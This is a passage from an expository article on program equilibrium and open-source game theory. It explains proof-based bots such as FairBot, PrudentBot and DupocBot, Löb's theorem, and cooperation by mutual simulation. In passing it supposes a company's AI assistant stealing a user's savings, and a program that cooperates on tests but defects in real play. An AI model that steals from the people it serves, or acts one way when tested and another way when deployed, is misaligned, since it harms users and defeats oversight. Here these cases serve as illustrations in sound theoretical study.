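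FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. This rule also breaks the tie between mutual cooperation and mutual defection in the approach of van der Hoek and colleagues, because the programs act on a proof that both cooperate but would not act on a proof that both defect.

### Why FairBot is safe to submit

FairBot cooperates only if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that the other program cooperates with it. Peano arithmetic is sound, so whenever FairBot cooperates, the other program does too, and FairBot can't be exploited.

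It also follows that two FairBots are a program equilibrium, as an appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) argues. Suppose Ann submits FairBot and Ben considers some other program. If FairBot cooperates with Ben's program, then Ben's program cooperates too, and Ben earns 2. If FairBot defects, Ben earns 0 or −1. So he can't do better than the 2 he gets by submitting FairBot.

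If the code Ann's program reads is the code Ben's machine runs, Ben's program cannot let Ann's complete its proof of cooperation and then defect at the last moment. Critch considers two programs running in separate rooms, each due to print its answer at the same time. What Ben's machine prints has no effect on Ann's, so printing D seems to gain him 1. But his machine prints D only if his code makes it do so, and Ann's program would not have found a proof that such code cooperates.

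### PrudentBot

FairBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, although it could safely earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to argue that this is a mistake rather than decency. You have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could have mutated and put you in hospital, where it would have had a small chance of starting a large outbreak, but it didn't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot, yet few people would feel obliged to cooperate in return by going out and spreading it.

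"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" therefore proposes PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and also defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with everything, including DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

PrudentBot has to look for the proof about DefectBot in a stronger system than PA. Suppose the opponent is FairBot, which defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can easily prove that DefectBot defects. But an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, so to show that no such proof exists, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

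Löb's theorem states that if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves □P → P, meaning "if PA proves P, then P is true", then PA also proves P. Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □P → P is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

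PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. In PA+1 it is easy to prove that FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot, and PA can confirm that PA+1 contains these proofs. Both programs therefore pass the DefectBot test, and as before, a proof that either program cooperates makes the other cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other, and so do two PrudentBots. If PrudentBot looked for both proofs in PA, it would defect against its own copy.

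To cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot, a program must check how its opponent treats some third program, such as DefectBot. Suppose a program X checks only what can be proved about how its opponent treats X. If X provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with X. CooperateBot also provably cooperates with X, so X cannot distinguish the two and must cooperate with both. Barasz and colleagues prove this for every program whose choice depends only on such provability questions.

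The table gives the payoff to the player who submits the program on the left.

| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against CliqueBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

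PrudentBot does as well as any program here except against CliqueBot. It isn't the best program in general, though, because the rules allow opponents that single it out for defection. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot. They think nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they found no formal definition of "best" that would justify ignoring it.

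### Putting a limit on the search

FairBot as described can't run on a real computer, because if no proof exists, its search never ends and it never outputs D. It needs a limit k on the length of the proofs it considers. Critch and colleagues call the limited version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", or DupocBot.

```
def DupocBot(other_program):
    search all proofs of at most k symbols
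    if one of them proves that other_program(DupocBot) == C:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

DupocBot always finishes, and it is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. But the limit on proof length seems to bring back the original worry, since a proof that two copies cooperate might always be slightly too long for them to find.

Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem that deals with this. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k symbols", and let P(k) be a statement about programs with limit k. Suppose the proof system can show, for all large k, that

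$$\Box_k P(k) \to P(k).$$

Suppose it is provable that, for every k, P(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then for every k above some threshold, P(k) has such a proof. Let P(k) be the statement "two copies of DupocBot with limit k cooperate". The condition holds because a proof of cooperation within the limit makes both copies cooperate. Two copies therefore cooperate whenever k is above the threshold.

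The proof fits within the limit because one general argument covers all large values of k. The proof for a particular k is that argument with the number written in, which takes about as many symbols as k has digits. Doubling k doubles the space available but adds only one binary digit to the proof.

Critch also extended the result to programs with different code and different search limits, provided that each one cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Each program's search limit must also grow with the length of the program it is reading, since longer programs require longer proofs. In *Math for AI Safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine refers to a "repaired cooperation argument" for Critch's work, which suggests that the original had a gap. Duclaux and colleagues have separately proved that two copies of DupocBot cooperate.

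The programs can even choose their actions randomly. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other program cooperates with probability at least q. When q is 0.9, two copies both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

The drawback of this limit is that DupocBot defects against some cooperative programs, because their code is too complicated for a proof of k symbols or fewer to show that they would cooperate. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it rewards people for writing programs whose cooperation is easy to verify.

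### The program that gives the benefit of the doubt

CupodBot cooperates by default and defects only if it finds a proof, of at most k symbols, that the other program defects against it. If k is 10, it cooperates with DefectBot because 10 symbols are too few to prove that DefectBot defects, but if k is a billion, it easily finds the proof and defects.

CupodBot appears friendlier. It never exploits another program, because it defects only when it can prove that the other will defect. One would expect two copies to find no proof of defection and to cooperate.

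Two copies of CupodBot with limit k defect against each other. Let P(k) now be the statement that they both defect. If P(k) has a short enough proof, both copies find it and defect, so □ₖP(k) → P(k), and the bounded theorem implies that such a proof exists. The reasoning is the same as for DupocBot, with C and D exchanged. The default action doesn't affect the outcome, because both copies find the proof and take the action it triggers.

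Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, but they conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They saw that symmetry should help settle the question, because the two programs are mirror images and so should take opposite actions. But the proof system might treat the letters C and D differently, and then a proof about one program might not have a mirror image of the same length.

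Duclaux and colleagues solved this by choosing a proof system in which C and D are interchangeable. They add two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping C and D throughout a proof then gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols.

Suppose DupocBot plays x and CupodBot plays y. Swapping C and D everywhere turns each program into the other, so the new CupodBot, which was DupocBot before the swap, must play the opposite of x. But this is the same match as before, in which CupodBot played y. So y is the opposite of x, and exactly one of the programs cooperates. It can't be DupocBot, because DupocBot is unexploitable. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit k.

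| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against DupocBot | against CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

These payoffs assume a large limit. Against all four programs, the suspicious DupocBot does at least as well as the trusting CupodBot.

Strictly, the result for DupocBot against CupodBot holds for the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues chose. The symmetry argument would not apply in a lopsided system where statements about C are shorter than statements about D. Such a system would be an odd choice, though, and nothing suggests that a different proof system would usually change the result.

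### Checking the results by machine

Even specialists make mistakes in this area. Critch and colleagues describe a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". In a question they mark as easy, they ask what DIMCID does against CooperateBot and incorrectly answer that it cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues show that DIMCID defects. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove the conditional, and finding that proof would make DIMCID defect. So "DIMCID defects" is another statement that would be true if it had a short enough proof, and by the bounded theorem it has one when the limit k is large. The argument doesn't depend on what the opponent does, so for large k DIMCID defects against every program, just like DefectBot.

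To guard against such slips, Duclaux and colleagues wrote out the whole theory in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, so readers don't have to trust the agents, though they still have to trust the underlying logic library and ten definitions, such as that of a proof's length. Lean can't check whether a definition captures what its author meant.

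More than half of the lines establish a single step in the bounded theorem, which is that the proof system can confirm its own proofs without using too many symbols. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the number of symbols needed to confirm a proof is proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a much weaker bound, the sixteenth power of the length, and show that it is enough for the theorem.

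They then worked through all 78 pairings of twelve programs, counting each program's match against itself. They settled 69 of them.

### When a proof has to show that a search failed

The other nine pairings depend on an unsolved problem. In each, one program acts as it does because its search fails, and the other can respond properly only if it finds a short proof of that failure.

A proof search can fail without there being a short proof that it failed. Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found one, it would cooperate, and the proof would be of something false, which is impossible in a sound system. So the search fails and AntiBot defects. But no proof of at most k symbols can establish that AntiBot defects by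 showing that its search failed, because the search would have found that proof. At least some failures therefore take more than k symbols to prove.

Nobody knows in general how many more. The answer depends on how long a proof must be to show that the system has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. The system can prove this for any particular n, because there are only finitely many candidates to check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of such a proof must be at least some fixed power of n, though the power may be a small fraction. It is still unknown whether about n symbols are enough.

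This can affect the outcome of a game. Suppose a program cooperates with everything except CupodBot, which it identifies by searching for a proof that the text it is reading is CupodBot's. Against DupocBot, this search fails and the program cooperates. DupocBot would also cooperate if it could prove that the program will, but it would have to prove within its limit that the search fails. DupocBot earns either 2 or 3, depending on the answer to the open problem.

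Limiting proof length also causes a problem for PrudentBot, which is the more important case. With unlimited proofs, PrudentBot could use PA+1, which assumes that PA is consistent. Duclaux and colleagues study a PrudentBot that uses the same limit k for both of its searches, so it has to prove the fact it needs about consistency from scratch within that limit. Two copies cooperate if the proof fits. Otherwise they defect, and PrudentBot and DupocBot also defect against each other. A natural remedy would be to allow a much longer search for the proof about DefectBot, just as the original uses a stronger system for it, but the settled pairings don't include such a program.

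### Could anyone run these programs?

The searches described so far are hopeless in practice. DupocBot tries every text in alphabetical order and checks whether it is a proof. With 50 different characters, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts that are 100 characters long, and a proof about two programs would be much longer than that. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that the computations might be intractably long and that the exchange of source code is artificial. They claim only to have shown that this sort of cooperation is possible.

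Critch and colleagues are more hopeful, because their theorems don't depend on the order in which a program tries candidate proofs. If the first candidate happens to be the right proof, two copies of DupocBot cooperate in a fraction of a second. Existing proof software also searches far more efficiently than by trying texts in alphabetical order. They conjecture that two DupocBots could run on an ordinary home computer, and offer this as a challenge.

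Putting the right proof first moves some of the work from the program to the programmer, who has to anticipate the opponent. CliqueBot with a list of acceptable texts has the same problem. But a suggested proof is much safer than a list entry because DupocBot still checks it. A bad suggestion wastes a little time but can't lead to exploitation. A suggested proof can also cover every opponent to which the same reasoning applies, while a list entry covers only one text.

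Critch's theorem guarantees that there is a threshold for the limit k but doesn't give its value, and Levine lists calculating an explicit threshold as an open problem. The argument Duclaux and colleagues use to prove their bound needs k to be larger than the sixteenth power of its own number of binary digits, which, ignoring constants, happens only once k passes about 10³². The argument doesn't guarantee cooperation below that size, but two copies may well start to cooperate at a far smaller k. Levine suggests finding out by experiment, with a weaker proof system and two specific programs.

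Duclaux and colleagues describe the searches as finite but impractical, so they used machine-checked proofs to establish what the programs would do, without running them. The proofs are very strong evidence that two large enough DupocBots cooperate, but the researchers don't estimate how long the programs would take. A program could avoid the search by running the other program to see what it does, but two programs that each start by running the other will never finish.

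## How can programs cooperate by simulating each other?

Running a program is usually much easier than proving something about it. Ann could therefore submit a program that runs Ben's program, giving it her own program as input, and copies the move it outputs.

```
def CopyBot(other_program):
    return other_program(CopyBot)
```

This works well if only Ann does it. If Ben's program outputs a move without running anything, he gets 2 when it cooperates and 0 when it defects, so he does better by cooperating. But if Ben submits CopyBot too, each program keeps running the other and neither ever outputs a move.

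FairBot avoids a similar circularity because Löb's theorem guarantees a finite proof that both programs cooperate. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) gives a solution that needs no logical proof, in which the program occasionally cooperates without running its opponent.

### Cooperating blindly now and then

The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε, such as 0.1. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its move.

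```
def GroundedFairBot(other_program):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return other_program(GroundedFairBot)
```

Suppose Ann and Ben both submit it with ε = 0.1. Ann's program has a 10% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs Ben's program, which has a 10% chance of stopping there and a 90% chance of running Ann's again, and so on. The chance of a chain of at least n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 0.5% for 50 simulations and 0.003% for 100. It shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the program halts with probability 1. Adding up these chances gives the average number of simulations:

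$$(1-\varepsilon) + (1-\varepsilon)^2 + (1-\varepsilon)^3 + \dots = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.1, this is 9.

The chain can end only when one of the programs cooperates without simulating. The program that ran it copies the C, and so does each earlier program in the chain, back to the first. Two copies therefore always cooperate, although both use random numbers and their chains may differ in length. The programs still cooperate if their spacing or variable names differ, or if Ann and Ben choose different values of ε.

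### Why full cooperation is the best reply

Suppose Ann submits the ε-grounded FairBot and Ben considers a program that cooperates with it with probability p. Ann's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Ben gains 3 whenever her program cooperates and pays 1 whenever his does, so he expects

$$3(\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)p) - p = 3\varepsilon + (2 - 3\varepsilon)p.$$

Ben's expected payoff rises with p as long as ε is below 2/3, so he does best by always cooperating, which earns him 2. With ε = 0.1, he would get 1.15 by cooperating half the time and 0.3 by always defecting. If ε were above 2/3, Ann's program would cooperate unconditionally so often that Ben would do better by defecting.

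Ben can't gain from a program meant to cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because in this model the program receives the same input in both and can't distinguish them.

For other payoffs, the condition is 1 − ε > c/b. Tit for tat sustains cooperation in the repeated game when w > c/b, so the chance of another simulation, 1 − ε, plays the same role as the chance of another round, w. Oesterheld designed the program with this similarity in mind. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real game corresponds to the last.

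The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so unlike FairBot it can be exploited. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chain of simulations longer. Tit for tat has a similar weakness, since it loses 1 to a constant defector in the first round.

| ε | Average simulations between two copies | Its payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
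| **0.1** | 9 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| **0.01** | 99 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| **0.001** | 999 | −0.001 | 0.003 |

For short programs, 99 simulations take almost no time, but they could require a lot of computation if each player submits a large program. In *49*, an interview with Oesterheld for the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) called the long chain a little wasteful, since the programs only pass the same answer back and forth. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, could recognise the pattern and skip to the answer.

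Oesterheld also showed how to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs, if they react only to the opponent's last move. The program inherits properties of the strategy, including how much an opponent can exploit it. The method doesn't work for strategies with a longer memory, such as defecting forever after a single defection, because the program runs only one simulation.

Like FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2 when it could earn 3. Oesterheld told Filan that this may not be so bad if a clever opponent wrote the CooperateBot. Suppose Ben picks his program at random from a long list. The first program is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. If Ann's program exploits CooperateBot, she gains 1 when she meets it but loses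 3 when she meets the second program. Exploiting CooperateBot therefore raises her expected payoff only if Ben is more than three times as likely to pick it as the second program. Filan replied that people do submit naive programs to real tournaments, and Oesterheld agreed that in those tournaments one should mostly try to exploit them.

### Meeting a program that searches for proofs

Suppose Ann submits the ε-grounded FairBot and Ben submits the FairBot that searches for proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the two programs cooperate.

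1. If A is provable, Ben's program cooperates, because that is how FairBot works.
2. If Ben's program cooperates, so does Ann's, either blindly or by copying.
3. So if A is provable, A is true. The proof system can itself establish this, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves A.
4. Ben's program finds the proof and cooperates, and so does Ann's.

Critch and colleagues had proposed another program, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". When the other program is Ann's, that statement follows directly from step 2, without Löb's theorem.

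PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with Ann's program, because it requires a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot, and Ann's program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld relaxes the requirement so that the other program only has to defect against DefectBot with some minimum probability θ. PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If Ben sets θ to 0.95 and Ann sets ε to 0.1, her program defects against DefectBot only 90% of the time. Ben's program therefore defects against hers, which still cooperates 10% of the time.

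Cooperation is the best reply to each of these four programs, so any two of them form a program equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3 and θ is at most 1 − ε. CliqueBot is incompatible with all four.

FairBot already let strangers cooperate without writing the same code. Oesterheld's result means that they don't have to agree on a method of cooperating either, although someone who uses PrudentBot has to allow for other people's choice of ε.

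The proofs assume unlimited searches, although Oesterheld thinks a limit on proof length matters little here for FairBot. Simulating an opponent that searches for proofs still takes the computation of that search, because Ann's program has to run all of Ben's. Simulation helps most with programs that are hard to prove anything about. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, which another program may be able to run even if nobody can interpret it.

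### A third player

The obvious way to include a third player, Carol, is for each program to simulate both of the others with probability 1 − ε, but these simulations can run forever. With ε = 0.1, the first program starts 1.8 simulations on average, those start 3.24 more, and those start 5.8 more. Cooper and colleagues' equation implies that the chance of the simulations ever stopping is ε/(1 − ε) when ε is below 1/2, or one in nine when ε = 0.1.

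In some games one simulation is enough. Suppose each of the three players can either give everyone 1, including themselves, or keep 2. A program can pick one of the other two at random, simulate it and copy its move. If Ben defects some of the time, his defections spread to Ann and Carol often enough to leave him no better off, provided ε is at most 1/3. The programs don't need to identify who defected first, because a defection by any player lowers the payoffs of the other two.

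In other games the punishment has to fall on the right player. Suppose Ben and Carol can each either give 3 to each of the three players or keep 8, while Ann can only take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. Ben gains 5 by keeping the 8, and he loses more than that only if Carol withholds her 3 and Ann takes 3 from him. But if Ann's program simulates only Ben's program and finds that it defects, it can't determine which of them to punish, because Ben's program may have been punishing a defection by Carol's.

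Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, two numbers come before 0.04, so the program acts as if it were in the third round of a repeated game. It reconstructs the earlier rounds by simulating all three players, including itself.

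- For the first round, it removes two numbers from the front of the list. The simulated programs start with 0.04, so they choose their moves without simulating anything.
- For the second round, it removes one number. The simulated programs start with 0.35, so they first simulate the first round and then respond to it.

Every branch stops at 0.04, so the tree can't grow forever. Many branches repeat the same calculation, and the average running time is finite only if the program saves and reuses results. The program now has the whole history of the imagined game, so it can punish whoever defected first.

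With a shared list, simulation can sustain any combination of payoffs that the players could reach together, provided each player gets more than the others could limit that player to. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer obtain the same kind of result in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) with a device that simulates the whole game for all the players at once. The simulated players may also have such a device, as may the players in their simulation, and so on. Because the deepest simulation finishes first, the players are effectively playing an infinitely repeated game.

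### When each program draws its own numbers

Strangers may not have a source of random numbers that they all trust. Each program can instead draw its own list of random numbers and pass shortened versions of it to the programs it simulates. The programs still halt, but Ben's program may act differently on Ann's list than on its own. Ann's and Carol's programs may get different results when they simulate Ben's, which makes it harder for them to punish him together.

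Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If the first pirate alone tries to run off with the gold, he gets 14, drops the rest in the sea and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces an equal split and everyone gets 9.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, based on a random number that stays the same throughout another program's simulation. Running the simulation for more rounds then doesn't make a defection easier to catch. The other two programs each detect a defection at most 3/4 of the time, independently, so both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time. The first pirate therefore averages at least 10.75, more than he gets by cooperating. If the others respond by grabbing gold themselves, he still averages about 10.66. With a shared list, the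 other two programs would detect the defection and hire the lawyer together.

Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely only on running one another can't sustain full cooperation in the pirates' problem, however clever the simulation, unless they use endless loops as a threat. Programs that compare texts can, by Tennenholtz's original theorem. Simulation therefore tolerates differences in code but can't sustain some of the cooperative outcomes that comparing texts can.

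Ann and Ben don't have this problem in their prisoner's dilemma. Each player's payoff there is a sum of separate parts, 3 if the other player cooperates and −1 if they cooperate themselves. Cooper and colleagues prove that in every game with this property, private random numbers are enough to sustain any payoffs that the players can reach by choosing independently, provided each player does strictly better than under the worst punishment. The game in which Ann moves 3 between Ben and Carol also has this property, and their programs sustain cooperation there if ε is below 1/6.

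Running the same program twice can also help. Suppose Ann has 3, which she can keep or send to Ben. If she sends it, it doubles to 6, and Ben either keeps everything or returns 4 and keeps 2. Ben submits a program that always returns 4. Ann submits one that runs Ben's program twice, with separate random numbers, and sends the money only if his program returns 4 both times.

If Ann's program ran Ben's only once, he could gain by keeping everything a quarter of the time. Her program would send the money with probability 3/4, and Ben would average 3 when it did, so he would expect 2.25 instead of 2. With two runs, her program sends the money with probability 9/16, and he expects only 1.69. The programs that Cooper and colleagues designed for private random numbers can't sustain this outcome. Nobody yet knows exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain without a shared list.

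### Paying to run the other player's code

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study a game in which only one player can simulate the other, and doing so reduces its own payoff. A player that simulates learns the other player's exact move and then makes the best reply to it.

In their main example, Alice is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If Bobble cooperates, she and Bobble make a profit of $50,000 and split it equally. But Bobble could instead instruct the assistant to take all $150,000. Alice expects this, so she walks away and neither gains anything.

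Bobble now shares enough of the code for Alice to test the assistant at a cost of $7,000. Bobble would steal if she never tested it, but if she always did, Bobble would always cooperate and the fee would be wasted. In the cooperative equilibrium, Alice tests with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts the assistant without testing it, while Bobble steals with probability 7%.

Neither Alice nor Bobble can do better. If Bobble steals, it has a one-in-six chance of getting $150,000, which averages $25,000, the same as cooperating. Alice averages $16,250 whether she trusts blindly (0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000) or pays the fee for a test that protects her from theft (0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000).

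If the fee is lower, Bobble steals less often, only 1% of the time at a fee of $1,000. Alice still tests with probability 5/6, because that makes Bobble indifferent between stealing and cooperating. The old equilibrium also remains at any positive fee, since Alice has no reason to pay for a test if she expects Bobble to steal anyway.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation for a low fee can help both players whenever the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the player being simulated. More precisely, suppose both would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if that player could commit to a move first. Then, leaving aside cases where certain payoffs are tied, a low enough fee creates an equilibrium that is better for both.

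Ann and Ben's prisoner's dilemma isn't a game of this kind, because Ann's best reply is to defect whatever a simulation of Ben shows. She would therefore never give up any of her payoff to simulate him. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this problem because Ann commits in advance to a program that copies Ben's move even when defecting would give her a higher payoff.

Simulation can also do harm. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. Simulation can also hurt the simulator, even when it is free and voluntary. In one game, the simulator would ordinarily get 2 and the other player 1. Free simulation adds an equilibrium in which the other player chooses a less convenient move, expecting the simulator to find out and give way. The simulator then gets 1 and the other player 2.

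Simulation hurts both players if their cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose Alice and Bob can start a business that earns each of them 100, after which Alice puts her share in an account with a four-letter password. If Bob can't simulate Alice, he won't risk prison by guessing the password. If he can easily simulate her, he could learn the password and empty the account, so Alice refuses to start the business.

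## How much of the other program has to be visible?

The programs described so far read or run the other player's entire program. In practice, a player may have only partial access. A company might let outsiders test its software without showing them the code, or two players might know only that the same firm wrote both of their programs. Duclaux and colleagues extended program games to cases like these.

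### A belief in place of the code

In this model, Ann's program receives a belief about Ben's program instead of its text. The belief is a list of probabilities for the programs that Ben might have submitted. Ben's actual program determines this belief, but different programs can produce similar or identical beliefs. If every program produces a belief that identifies it with certainty, this is the ordinary program game. If all programs produce the same belief, Ann's program gets no information about Ben's, and the players are back in the base game.

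Ann's program also needs a rule for acting on uncertain information. It adds up the probabilities of all the programs it would cooperate with if it were sure of facing them, and cooperates if the total reaches a level α, called the caution parameter. Suppose Ann submits DupocBot with a caution of 0.8, and it is given a 70% probability that Ben's program is DupocBot, 15% that it is CooperateBot and 15% that it is DefectBot. DupocBot would cooperate with the first two, whose probabilities total 85%, so it cooperates, but with a caution of 0.9 it would defect.

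Unlike the original, this DupocBot can be exploited. If Ben submitted a DefectBot that produces this belief, Ann's program cooperates and she gets −1. Her program's proofs are still correct, but they are about programs Ben might have submitted, not the one he did submit.

### Changes that don't show

Suppose Ben's program has a million lines, and Ann's program can read all of them except the last, which is either "return C" or "return D". Ann's program receives the same input in both cases, so it makes the same move. If it cooperates, Ben gets 2 with "return C" and 3 with "return D". He therefore chooses "return D", and Ann has no reason to submit a program that cooperates with his, even though it can read the other 999,999 lines.

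Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program they submit and whatever belief it receives, they could replace it with a program that looks the same to the opponent's program but makes any move they like. If both players have undetectable deviations, then the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the equilibria of the base game. (The theorem covers equilibria in which neither player chooses a program or a move at random.)

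The reason is that Ben could always switch to a program that looks the same to Ann's program but makes a different move. Ann's program would receive the same belief as before, so its move would not change. Ben is therefore choosing between C and D against a fixed move, as in the base game, and in equilibrium his program must already make the best reply to it. The same is true of Ann, so their two moves are an equilibrium of the base game. Conversely, every equilibrium of the base game is still an equilibrium outcome here, as it is in the ordinary program game.

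In the prisoner's dilemma, neither player cooperates in an equilibrium of this kind if even one of them can deviate undetectably. If Ben can, the argument shows that his program defects in every such equilibrium, so Ann does better by submitting DefectBot than by cooperating.

Testing a program has the same weakness if the tests differ from the real game. Ben's program could cooperate on every test input and defect on all others. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this problem because its test is identical to the real game.

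### Eight programs under partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues also calculated what happens between these extremes, using the same payoffs as Ann and Ben's game. They used eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that run the opponent against a test program and respond to what the opponent does. Of these four, TitForTatBot copies the opponent's move against CooperateBot, and OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.

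The beliefs come from two kinds of signal, each based on a different distance between programs. For behavioural signals, the distance is the number of the eight opponents that the two programs treat differently. For textual signals, it is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program. In both cases, the closer a program is to the one the opponent submitted, the higher the probability it gets.

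Suppose Ben submits DupocBot and each extra difference in behaviour cuts a program's probability to a third. TitForTatBot, OBot and CupodBot each differ from DupocBot against two opponents, so each gets a ninth of DupocBot's probability. The resulting belief is 72% for DupocBot, 8% for each of these three and 4% for the other four programs together. If Ann also submits DupocBot, her program would cooperate with DupocBot, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot, which together have just over 80% of the probability. It therefore cooperates at a caution of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

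The transparency level is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. At 0 the signal gives no information about the opponent, and at 1 it identifies the opponent's program. The table gives the lowest level at which the eight programs have an equilibrium with full cooperation.

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Textual signals |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
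| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

A level of 0.48 leaves about as much uncertainty as three equally likely programs would, and a level of 0.14 leaves about as much as six would. Textual signals sustain cooperation at lower levels when programs are not very cautious, but behavioural signals do better at 0.8 and 0.9.

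The change is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium leads to mutual defection at a transparency level of 0.47, and a fully cooperative one appears at 0.48. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation. Below it, most settled on mutual defection, but in three narrow ranges they kept cycling, with mutual cooperation about 20% of the time.

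The theorem on undetectable deviations doesn't explain these thresholds. As soon as transparency rises above 0, the eight programs all produce slightly different beliefs, so every switch is detectable in principle. But a slight difference rarely changes what the opponent does. With no information, each program has a probability of 12.5%, so the three that DupocBot would cooperate with total 37.5%. That is below the required level for every caution level in the table, so DupocBot defects against everyone until the signals are strong enough to lift the total above it.

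More cautious programs need more transparency, as the rule for cooperating almost guarantees. The exact thresholds depend heavily on the choice of programs. In particular, the players can't write a new program designed to look like DupocBot and defect against it. The closest program in the set is OBot, which defects against DupocBot but also treats TitForTatBot differently. In an open competition, somebody would try to write a better imitation, and the theorem implies that if the imitation were perfect, DupocBot could not cooperate with its copies in equilibrium.

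Duclaux and colleagues tested partial transparency only on this set. The results for two of its pairings depend on the unsolved question of how long a proof must be to show that a search failed. If the answer differs from the one assumed, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it is also possible in some ranges of low transparency and not in between. There is also no proof that more transparency always helps.

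### Seeing only how similar the programs are

Cooperation is possible even if the programs receive only a single number about each other, provided that it changes when a player's behaviour does. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies players whose programs are told only how different they are from each other. A trusted mediator could supply this number, or the players might estimate it from knowing that both programs come from the same code base.

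Suppose Ann and Ben each choose a threshold for their program. Each program cooperates if the difference it observes between the two programs is no larger than its own threshold. The true difference is the gap between the thresholds, but each program observes this gap plus a separate random error, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0 and the error is never above 1, so both programs always cooperate.

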